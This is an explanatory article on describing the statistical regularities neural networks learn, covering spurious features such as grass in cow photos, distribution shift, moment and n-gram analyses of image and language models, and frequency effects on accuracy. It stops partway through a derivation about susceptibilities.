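# Describing the statistical regularities a neural network has learned, and finding which of them predict failure

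## What a learned regularity is and what counts as writing it down

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers give it examples instead of writing rules into it, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples well. A network trained on labelled photographs can name what is in new photographs, and one trained on text can continue new text, which is the basis of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. During training, the weights come to reflect how often things occur in the examples, which things occur together, and rules of thumb that usually give the right answer.

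Each of these facts is a regularity, which is any fact about a body of data that helps someone predict the data. A good test score does not show which regularities a network has learned. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics, simple rules that give the right answer on most inputs but not all. Writing a regularity down means putting it in a form that another person can check, such as a table of counts, a list of influential training examples, or a rule traced to particular neurons, the small computing units inside the network.

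### How training works

Some process in the world produces photographs or sentences, some far more often than others. The input distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur. Nobody can observe it directly, so engineers work from a finite sample, the training set, and usually a second sample that they hold back for testing.

They also choose a loss, a number for how wrong an answer is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. That comes to zero if the network gave it probability 1, to about 0.69 for a coin flip, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, set out the two averages that matter, with w for the weights, x for an input, y for its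 right answer, f for the network and ℓ for the loss:

true risk: R(w) = E[ ℓ(y, f_w(x)) ]

empirical risk: R̂(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(y_i, f_w(x_i))

The true risk is the expected loss over everything the distribution might produce. Engineers care about this quantity but cannot compute it. They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples they have. Training lowers the empirical risk by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the batch's average loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats, often millions of times.

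Language models fit the same scheme. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a sequence of tokens, and the right answer is the token that came next in the text.

The network computes in layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activations at any depth are therefore the encoded input plus everything the earlier layers added.

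### Cows on grass

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran holiday-style pictures of cows through a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water and seashore and left out cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the case into a thought experiment, since borrowed by much of the field, in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using a training set where most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts.

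Suppose the training set holds 500 images of cows, 450 on grass and 50 on sand, and 500 images of camels, 450 on sand and 50 on grass.

A frequency describes how often one thing occurs, such as grass appearing in half of the photographs. A correlation links two things. For example, 90% of the grass photographs show a cow, compared with 50% of all photographs. Both facts would be true even if nobody had trained a network on these photographs. A heuristic is a procedure that something carries out. The heuristic "if there is grass, answer cow; if there is sand, answer camel" gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 photographs.

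A network that ignores the picture and gives each animal 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A network that looks only at the background, and gives 90% to the animal that usually goes with it, has an average loss of about 0.33. The formula for the empirical risk includes nothing about why cows and grass go together, or whether they still will next year. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues complain that minimising training error leads to "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

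In this example, the animal's shape predicts the answer perfectly, so a network that used shape could bring the loss close to zero without using grass. But that doesn't make the method work in general, for two reasons.

An accidental clue can predict an outcome better than its cause does. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, equal to X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and Y produces an effect X₂, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The linear rule that best predicts Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² is 10, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, so the effect gets ten times the weight of the cause. If something else then starts to set X₂ (in their example it jumps to a million), the rule's predictions become absurd, while simply predicting that Y equals X₁ does no worse than before.

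The other reason is the order in which a network learns regularities during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs that are long strings of plus and minus ones. The right answer depends only on whether the first two values differ, but the third value agrees with the right answer in all but a small share of the examples. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third value first, exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the true rule. After about as much training as the true rule would need on its own, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the shortcut works and to zero on the rest. The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. Where the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the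 true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

Better image models still depend on background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) compared 35 models and found that accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points when objects were taken out of their natural surroundings. When shown only the background, the models still gave the exact right label about 13% of the time.

### What changes when the data change

The animal's shape is the target feature (also called the core feature), the property that determines the right answer by the task's definition. The grass is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. Formal definitions vary, but a good starting point is the intuition of Arjovsky and colleagues that a correlation is spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is target or spurious depends on the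 task, so grass would be the target feature for a program that sorts landscapes.

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of its inputs in use. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat each input as generated from a set of attributes, such as shape, colour, or the hospital where a scan was taken. They assume that a shift changes how often the attributes and their combinations occur, but not what a given combination looks like. This gives them three basic kinds of shift.

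Overall accuracy can fall when the mix of groups changes, even if accuracy on each group stays the same. Suppose the cow classifier is right on 98% of daylight photographs and 70% of dusk photographs. If 5% of photographs are taken at dusk, as in the training data, its overall accuracy is 96.6%. If half the photographs in use are taken at dusk, its overall accuracy drops to 84%.

The link between a feature and the label can change. If cows and camels each become as common on sand as on grass, the grass rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, which is chance.

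Some inputs may be wholly new, such as snow, which the rule doesn't cover because it is neither grass nor sand. Beery and colleagues measured something close to this with camera traps, the fixed automatic cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on other days at the same places and 41% at nine new places in the same region, though the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at the new places was still more than double. So the classifier had picked up more about the old places than the scenery around the animal.

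Two older terms divide the cases differently from these three. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the link from input to answer stays the same, and concept shift as a change in that link while the inputs stay the same. The right term can depend on what counts as the input. A cow on a dune is still a cow, so the move to the dunes is a covariate shift if the input is the whole photograph, but a concept shift if the input is only the background.

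Real-world data usually shifts in several ways at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models and found that several shifts together usually hurt performance more than one. But when they combined a hard shift with easier ones, the hard one tended to determine how much performance fell, and the others added little.

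### Four questions for any written-down regularity

Attempts to write regularities down produce very different things, and the same four questions help in judging all of them.

1. What is the object? A table, a vector, a score and a rule support different checks.
2. Does it describe the data, the network, or the relation between the two?
3. What shows that the network uses it?
4. Does it predict where the network will fail when the data change?

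Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat their choice of object as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still read information about a task from the combined activity of many cells, even after leaving out every cell that responds to it selectively. A researcher who had chosen single cells as the object would have missed this information.

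A written regularity can describe the data ("90% of the grass photographs show a cow"), the network ("this group of neurons is active when the picture is mostly green"), or the two together ("the network answers camel for most cows on sand"). These are easy to confuse, and Hu and colleagues caution that a model may rely on computations quite unlike the process that generated its data.

### Present, represented, used

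A regularity can be in the data without the network having learned it. Suppose every cow in the training set wears a small yellow ear tag, but the engineers shrink the photographs until the tags vanish. Tags and cows are perfectly correlated in the original photographs, but no network trained on the shrunken ones can learn that correlation. A network can also fail to learn a regularity that is visible in its inputs, as with the suppressed rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

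A regularity can also be represented but not used. It is represented if the activations carry it, which researchers usually test with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds had still learned the target features quite well. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the final activations into an answer, made them far less dependent on the background. The original last layer had given too little weight to features such as the cow's shape. In some cases this held even when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, which seems to conflict with the proof about plus and minus ones. That proof concerns a very small network and a true rule much harder to learn than the shortcut, so how far it applies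 to large image models is an open question.

Probes therefore cannot establish whether a network uses a piece of information, and they can be wrong in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, overwriting the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but overwriting them no longer affected the answer.

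A better way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to remove or alter it and see whether the output changes as expected. Disabling part of the network to do this is called ablation. Ablation can mislead, because other parts may compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the brain stops the singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there soon recover.

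A network can use a regularity without harm until the data change. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in a set of photographs and trained classifiers on them. Each classifier's score was the probability that it rated a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. On new pictures with the same watermark pattern, the score was 0.92, slightly higher than that of classifiers trained without the misleading link and tested on data like their own training set. When half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark, the score fell to 0.79.

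The same experiment casts doubt on importance maps, a popular kind of evidence. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the answer. All five mapping methods that Clark and colleagues tried highlighted the watermark, even for classifiers that had never seen a watermark in training. The maps were mostly picking out sharp edges.

Even solid evidence that a network uses a regularity is not enough to predict when it will fail. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model in whose training text all doctors are male and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and both readings fit every sentence in the training text. Only a woman doctor, or a man in some other job, could distinguish them. To predict failure, a description must specify what the model will do in such cases before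 anyone tests them. Prediction also requires some idea of how the data will change. Knowing that a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows is enough to predict trouble with cows on a beach, but not what the classifier will do with a cow in the snow.

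## Frequency tables and averages as a description of what was learned

The most direct way to describe a regularity is to count. A frequency table for a body of text lists how often each word occurs, and a longer table can list how often one word follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In photographs, every pixel is a number, so we can average a pixel's brightness over all the photographs of cows, or calculate how much two pixels tend to be bright together. These counts and averages describe the data, but whether they also describe a network trained on the data depends a good deal on how long it has been trained.

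Statisticians call these averages moments. A moment is the average of a product of input numbers. The average of one pixel is a first-order moment, and the average product of two pixels is a second-order one. Subtracting the product of the two pixels' averages from the second-order moment gives their covariance, which is positive when the pixels tend to be bright together. A third-order moment is the average product of three pixels. The table grows quickly with the order. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, so its second-order table has over nine million entries and its third-order table about 29 billion, counting repeats.

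### Averages first, finer structure later

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed that a classifier first separates classes by their low-order moments and uses higher-order moments only later in training. They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

The order of learning can be worked out on paper for a single artificial neuron that learns to tell two clouds of points apart. At first, the neuron's weights line up with the direction from one cloud's average to the other's. Then they turn to account for the shape of the clouds, which requires second-order moments. After that, fourth-order moments move the dividing line towards the best possible position.

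An experiment with real networks used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The researchers made an artificial copy by drawing pictures for each class at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The copy preserved only the means and covariances of the real photographs in each class. They trained the same classifier twice from the same starting weights, once on the photographs and once on the copy, and tested both versions on real photographs. The two were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps. Versions trained on two more realistic copies, which came from image generators, matched the accuracy of the photograph-trained version for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

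For 50 steps, training on real photographs made the network no more accurate than training on a table of means and covariances. But equal accuracy is fairly weak evidence that the two versions learned the same thing, since they could have been right about different photographs.

### Grafting and deleting statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real data and tested them, at many points during training, on artificial data with known moments.

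They also gave a reason to expect low orders first. Take the pictures of one class, and suppose for simplicity that each picture is a single number x with mean μ. Write L(x) for the network's loss on x. If L is smooth enough, a Taylor series expresses it through its value and derivatives at μ, and averaging over all the pictures gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) · L″(μ) · E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) · L‴(μ) · E[(x − μ)³] + …

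The mean enters through L(μ). The first-order term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The second-order term contains the variance, and the third-order term contains a third-order moment. With many pixels, the second-order term becomes a sum over pairs of pixels, the third-order term becomes a sum over triples, and so on.

Each term multiplies a moment of the data by a derivative of the network's loss. If the derivatives from the third order up are negligible, changing the data's third-order moments can't affect the network's average loss. In an untrained network, the high-order terms should contribute little because the factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 shrink quickly. Training then increases the derivatives that match the data's moments. Belrose and colleagues argue that the low orders, which account for most of the loss at the start, would naturally grow first, though they offer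 this as an intuition without proving it.

A network can be said to use statistics up to order k if it meets two criteria. Giving pictures of class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network treat them as B, and deleting all information above order k should not make the network perform worse.

For grafting, they used optimal transport, which is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving each point as little as possible on average. If class P has mean m_P and covariance matrix Σ_P, and class Q has m_Q and Σ_Q, the edit is

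T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q, with A = Σ_P^(−1/2) · (Σ_P^(1/2) · Σ_Q · Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) · Σ_P^(−1/2)

For a single pixel, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose a pixel averages 0.7 in airplane pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.4 in cat pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2. An airplane picture with 0.8 at that pixel is one standard deviation above average, so the edit changes the value to 0.6, one standard deviation above the cat average. The full formula does this for all the pixels together and corrects their covariances too. Belrose and colleagues also tried gentler edits that mostly preserve the relations between pixels. After one of these edits, a picture of a Pekinese dog given the pixel values of a goldfish still plainly shows a dog, with reddish fur and slightly darker grass around it.

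The team deleted higher-order statistics by using maximum entropy. The Gaussian is the most random distribution with given means and covariances, in the sense that it contains no information beyond them. Gaussian draws can fall outside the range of valid pixel values, so the team also built sets of pictures that stay inside it, adjusting them step by step until they had the required means and covariances while keeping them as random as possible. To keep only first-order information, they drew every pixel independently. Handwritten digits remain easy to read without anything above second order, but CIFAR-10 pictures, such as those of cats and trucks, become unrecognizable.

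With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network that ignored the grafted statistics would score well below that on the edited pictures, since it would keep answering "airplane" when the target answer was "cat". All the networks scored well above 10% at some point. One design, ConvNeXt, gave the target class for over 40% of the pictures with grafted means and covariances after about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps. On the pictures with deleted statistics, accuracy peaked earlier and lower when only first-order information remained than when second-order information remained too. Early in training, some models were more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs.

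The networks' answers changed with the statistics, which is good evidence that the networks used them, but even at the peak more than half of the edited pictures were not classified as the target class. The effect also faded, and by the end of training accuracy on the artificial pictures had often fallen below 10%. On photographs of house numbers, no network did better than chance with first-order information alone, perhaps because the digits come in so many colours and fonts that average pixel values are little help in identifying the digit.

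A table of means and covariances is therefore a poor description of a fully trained image classifier. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) reach a similar view by considering the data. They argue that telling cats from dogs requires correlations among more than two pixels at a time, that real photographs contain many such correlations, and that current networks may fail to learn from data without them.

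It is also not settled that low order is what matters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that low-order statistics happen to describe those patterns well because of nature or the way people collect data. The two accounts make similar predictions for ordinary photographs.

### Word counts are averages too

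Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequency tables of text are also moments. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so single words are unigrams and pairs are bigrams. For example, in a language with two words, apple and pear, where every text is two words long, one-hot coding represents apple as (1, 0) and pear as (0, 1). Each text is then represented by its two codes written side by side.

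| Text | Code | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| apple apple | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |
| apple pear | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| pear apple | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.3 |
| pear pear | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.1 |

The first number in the code averages 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the probability that a text begins with apple. The fourth number also averages 0.6, the probability that a text ends with pear. The product of these two numbers is 1 for "apple pear" and 0 for every other text, so its average is 0.5, the frequency of that bigram. If the two words were independent, the bigram's frequency would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference of 0.14 is the covariance between the two numbers.

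The average of any product of these numbers is also a frequency, because the product is 1 when certain words stand in certain places and 0 otherwise. Squaring a number changes nothing, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, and the product of the first two numbers is always 0, because no word is both apple and pear. Longer texts and larger vocabularies work the same way, with n-grams of order k, including those with gaps, matching moments of order k. The team left n-grams with gaps out of its experiments. A language model first turns the one-hot codes into other numbers, but it does this by matrix multiplication, so two bodies of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order k still have the same moments up to order k afterwards.

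The deletion test therefore also works for language. Dividing the frequency of "apple pear" (0.5) by the frequency of "apple" as a first word (0.6) gives the probability that "pear" follows "apple", about 83%. A program can use such probabilities to write text, drawing each word based on the one before it. This produces the most random text with those bigram frequencies, just as the Gaussian produces the most random picture with given covariances.

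Belrose and colleagues ran the test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI has released copies of these models from many points in training. On text made from unigram and bigram tables, the models' loss fell until somewhere between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The first fall and the rise match the results on images. The second fall is probably related to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. Early in training, the largest model's loss was about the same throughout a passage. Later in training, its loss dropped as the passage went on, as one would expect if the model were working out the table along the way. The evidence for this explanation is mostly a matter of timing, and the smaller models' loss tended to rise again near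 the end of training.

A model can therefore do well on bigram text for two different reasons. At step 200, its predictions resemble the bigram table of its training data. By the end of training, it may instead be working out a new table from the text it is given, so low loss no longer indicates that it is using the table from training.

Models go through the same early sequence on ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 saved copies of models with three designs (transformer, Mamba and RWKV). Using sentences that none of the models had trained on, it compared the probability each model gave to a word with the word's n-gram probability in that model's training data. In all three designs, the predictions first resembled unigram frequencies, then bigrams, and so on up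 to 5-grams, moving away from the shorter n-grams as they approached the longer ones. The Mamba and RWKV models, however, were small and only briefly trained.

A word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its closeness in meaning to the preceding words together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. This peak comes early in training, when word frequency has its greatest influence. The share then drops sharply, and for the largest models it levels off at somewhat over half. Those models also start to do better than the small ones on standard tests during this late stage, so whatever makes a language model useful seems to lie largely in the part of its predictions that these three quantities don't explain. Some of the early influence of frequency remains even late in training, when the models still give common words more probability than the 5-gram table would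 justify.

### Matching a model with n-gram rules

A single table might be too crude, and a finished model could still be following many small tables, using a different one for each sentence. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far that idea goes. He built rules from up to seven tokens of preceding text, where each token is either kept, dropped, or replaced by a wildcard that matches anything. A rule then gives the next token t the probability

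R(t) = (times the pattern occurs in the training data followed by t) / (times the pattern occurs)

To predict the word after "the tired dog", one rule keeps all three words and looks up what followed that exact phrase. Another drops "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and pools what followed every phrase of the form "the … dog", including "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". There are several hundred such rules for a context of seven tokens.

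For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. On text outside the training data, the rule and the model had the same most likely token in 79% of cases for a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68% of cases for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. The TinyStories figure was 30% when the rules used only one token of context, and it rose steadily as they used more.

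These numbers are high, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. With hundreds of candidates, some rule will often agree with the model whatever it is doing. A rule fixed in advance that looks up the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens found in the training data matched the model only 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. Choosing the length of the run afterwards raised the TinyStories figure to about 65%, and allowing dropped tokens and wildcards accounted for the rest of the increase. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls his rules a description, not an explanation, because they don't determine in advance which rule will fit.

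A rule and the model can also agree on the top token but give different probabilities to the tokens below it. On average, turning the best rule's prediction into the model's would require moving about 27% of the probability from some tokens to others on TinyStories, and about 39% on Wikipedia.

The unmatched 21% and 32% are a mixture of cases, so they don't measure the share of a model's work that goes beyond looking things up. Some may depend on text more than seven tokens back, or on a pattern the model has picked up from the current document. Others may depend on categories of words, which a table of exact tokens cannot capture. Some are probably close to noise. Nguyen trained the same model five times, changing only the order of the training data, and found that predictions tended to lie close to some rule when the five runs agreed, but not when they varied. In one children's story about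 a girl who loved to climb, the next sentence began with "She". The model's first choice was "would", but the closest rule gave "climb", which was the right continuation, so it's hard to see anything deeper than a table in this mismatch.

Agreement between runs was also a better guide than frequency to whether the model's predictions would match the table. Among seven-token phrases that occurred only once in the training data, some predictions nearly matched the table and others had almost nothing in common with it.

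Nguyen did find one practical warning sign using the rules. When he trained a large model on TinyStories for too long, so that it began to memorise the stories and do worse on new ones, its loss on short stretches of the training text started to rise as well. An engineer could watch for that rise and stop training in time, without holding back any data for testing. The rise indicates memorisation, but not how the model would cope with a different kind of text.

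### A bigram table inside the network

The work above compares outputs, but Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the bigram table in the model's weights. They froze a trained model and gave each weight a switch between 0 and 1, except for the weights that encode and decode tokens and some that rescale activations. They trained the switches to make the remaining part of the model reproduce bigram predictions as closely as possible, with a penalty for every weight left on.

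In a Pythia model with a billion weights, a subnetwork containing only 0.17% of the weights searched made predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram table, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. More of the subnetwork's weights were in the first layer's block of neurons than in any other part of the network. In the full model, the first layer changes activations that represent the current token into ones closer to a prediction of the next token, and the subnetwork does much the same by itself.

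The bigram part was also still present at the end of training, long after the model's overall behaviour had shifted away from bigrams. It performed best around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the whole model had most resembled a bigram table. From its outputs alone, the model would seem to be moving away from bigrams while it was still getting better at them.

A search like this can find a bigram part even when the model doesn't use it. Chang and Bergen found bigram parts in untrained models with random weights, although the match was worse. Their main evidence that trained models use the bigram part is an ablation. When they switched off that part of a trained model, it produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token, while switching off an equal number of random weights in the same layers made almost no difference. They also searched separately for the small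 set of weights that best preserves the model's full behaviour, and it shared 15 times as many weights with the bigram part as expected by chance.

This shows that the model depends on those weights, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on them for bigrams. The damage was so general that the weights may well serve other purposes too, and Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses them for subtler predictions later in training.

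### Rare numbers and unlikely answers

If a model relies on how often things appear in its training data, it should do worse on rare ones. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model with public training data, and counted how often each number occurred in that data. Then they asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and compared its accuracy for the most frequent tenth of the first numbers with that for the least frequent tenth.

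With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. Where it got 88% right, the gap was 17 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the least frequent numbers occurred on the order of millions of times, so none was rare in the usual sense.

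These results count against the idea that GPT-J had learned a general method for multiplying, since a person who knows how to multiply has no special trouble with 23. They do not establish that frequency caused the errors, because some of the most common numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50, are also among the easiest to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues report correlations and did not train a second model on data with the frequencies changed.

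In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and his co-authors held the difficulty of the task more nearly constant. They reasoned that a system built to predict likely text should favour likely text even when a task has exactly one right answer. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how probable the answer is as a piece of text, and to a lesser degree on how probable the question is. One of their tests was the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one, but the language models they tested did better when the message was probable.

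OpenAI later trained a model called o1 to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview version from September 2024. o1 did much better than the earlier models on many of the tasks, but the pattern remained. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable.

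Task frequency affected o1 less than it affected earlier models, which were much better at common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of words, than at rare variants, such as using the second letters. On easy tasks, o1 did almost equally well on both. But when McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For acronyms, its accuracy was 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more thinking tokens on the rare one.

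The preview of o1 is now more than two years old, and its error rates are a poor guide to current models. The token counts may stay relevant for longer, because as models get better at a task, frequency can stop affecting their accuracy but still affect how many tokens they need.

These experiments come closer to a causal finding than the arithmetic did, because the researchers chose the hidden messages and kept the procedure the same. They support the claim that an improbable answer makes a given model more likely to fail. They don't establish that the training data are responsible, since improbable sentences may differ from probable ones in other ways. The direct test would be to change the frequencies in the training data and train again. Even then, the effect might not be simple. Biderman and colleagues discuss the goal of making image generators draw women in a given profession as often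 as women really work in it. Matching that proportion in the training pictures isn't enough to produce it in the output.

A frequency table can show roughly where errors will be more common, but not how much more common, which can depend on the model. Michaelov and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models keep predicting familiar phrases in places where they shouldn't, sometimes more than small models do. They suggest measuring how strongly a model favours common words and checking whether this predicts how often it makes that mistake, but leave the work to others.

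Razeghi and colleagues also found a case where a number's frequency did not predict errors. When GPT-J converted units of time, it made more errors on rarer numbers in every conversion except decades to years. Given eight examples of that conversion, it was almost perfect on rare and frequent numbers alike. The researchers acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that converting decades to years only requires adding a zero.

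## Patterns found by decomposing the data distribution

A table of n-grams has a separate entry for every phrase, so it records that "to" often follows "in order", "in response" and "were subjected" as three unrelated facts. A more useful description would group the phrases. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, do this with singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method for splitting a table of numbers into a few strong patterns and many weak ones. They call the patterns modes.

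Modes describe only the data. To find out which of them a network has learned, researchers estimate how its parts would respond if one piece of the data had slightly more weight.

### Splitting a table into modes

Singular value decomposition splits a table of conditional probabilities, with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, into a sum of simpler tables. Each simpler table is built from a mode, which consists of a list of numbers for the contexts, a list of numbers for the tokens, and a single number for the mode's strength. Each entry in the simpler table is the product of its context's number, its token's number, and the strength.

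Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, illustrate modes with the tokens that follow a full stop. A simplified version of their example has two equally common contexts. After context A, the next token is a capitalised word 90% of the time and a newline 10% of the time. After context B, these probabilities are reversed.

| Next token | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4 | 0.1 = 0.5 − 0.4 |
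| Newline | 0.1 = 0.5 − 0.4 | 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4 |

The 0.5 in every cell is the uniform mode. It is the best guess if you know that a sentence has ended but not which context it was in. The 0.4, which is added in two cells and subtracted in the other two, is the contrast mode. It separates contexts usually followed by capitals from those usually followed by newlines. A third context equally likely to be followed by either would have a zero in the contrast mode's list.

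Some contexts are more common than others, so Chen and Murfet multiply each column by the square root of its context's probability before they decompose the table. With two equally common contexts, this changes the strengths of the modes (to about 0.71 and 0.57) but not their patterns. If context A made up 90% of cases, the strengths would be about 0.86 and 0.28, and the stronger mode would favour capitals over newlines by about seven to one. The square root is a compromise between no weighting, which would count a context that occurs once as much as one that occurs a million times, and weighting by the full probability, which would make common contexts dominate even more.

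In one extreme case, modes are n-grams. If a context always leads to one continuation that never occurs elsewhere, the two form their own mode, whose strength is the square root of the phrase's frequency. If many contexts always lead to the same continuation, and no other context does, together they form a single mode.

Chen and Murfet found patterns close to this second kind in the Pile, the large text dataset used to train the Pythia models. One pairs "to" with "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Another pairs a comma with words that open a sentence, such as "Additionally" and "Similarly". Others involve closing brackets or newlines. Chen and Murfet left out the square-root weighting in this experiment, so these patterns only approximate modes as they define them.

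The examples also use contexts of at most three tokens, while language models read far longer ones. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens already allows over 100 trillion different three-token contexts. Most long contexts occur once or never, even in an enormous collection of text, so nobody can measure what usually follows them. This means nobody can compute the true modes of English text.

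### Measuring how a network responds to one token

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the network. It borrows the idea of susceptibility from physics, where a material's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Here the material is a trained network, and the field is a little extra weight on one piece of data, such as the token "to" after "in order".

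They measure the response in one component at a time, usually an attention head, which is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a component C, the observable φ_C(w) is how much the model's average loss rises when C's weights move away from their trained values and all the other weights stay put. Write ℓ_xy(w) for the loss on token y in context x, and L(w) for the average loss. The susceptibility is then

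χ_xy = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ]

The covariance is taken over many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, with low-loss settings more probable than high-loss ones.

The covariance gives the direction and size of the change in φ_C's average when token y gets a very small increase in weight in the data, without retraining the network. The added weight raises the loss of parameter settings that predict y badly, so they become less probable, and settings that predict y well become more probable. If φ_C tends to be high in the settings that predict y badly, its average falls.

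After each component's average is subtracted, a negative susceptibility indicates that changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make y less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the head helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head lowers the probability of y, for example by favouring another token.

To get the nearby settings, researchers start from the trained weights and take further training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards those weights, recording the losses periodically. The same recorded settings are used for every token, so the method can cover hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. For Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, Gordon and colleagues used four runs with 100 recorded settings each. They measured 32 components, which gave each token a vector of 32 susceptibilities.

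These vectors are connected to the modes by a formula that Gordon and colleagues derive:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − constant

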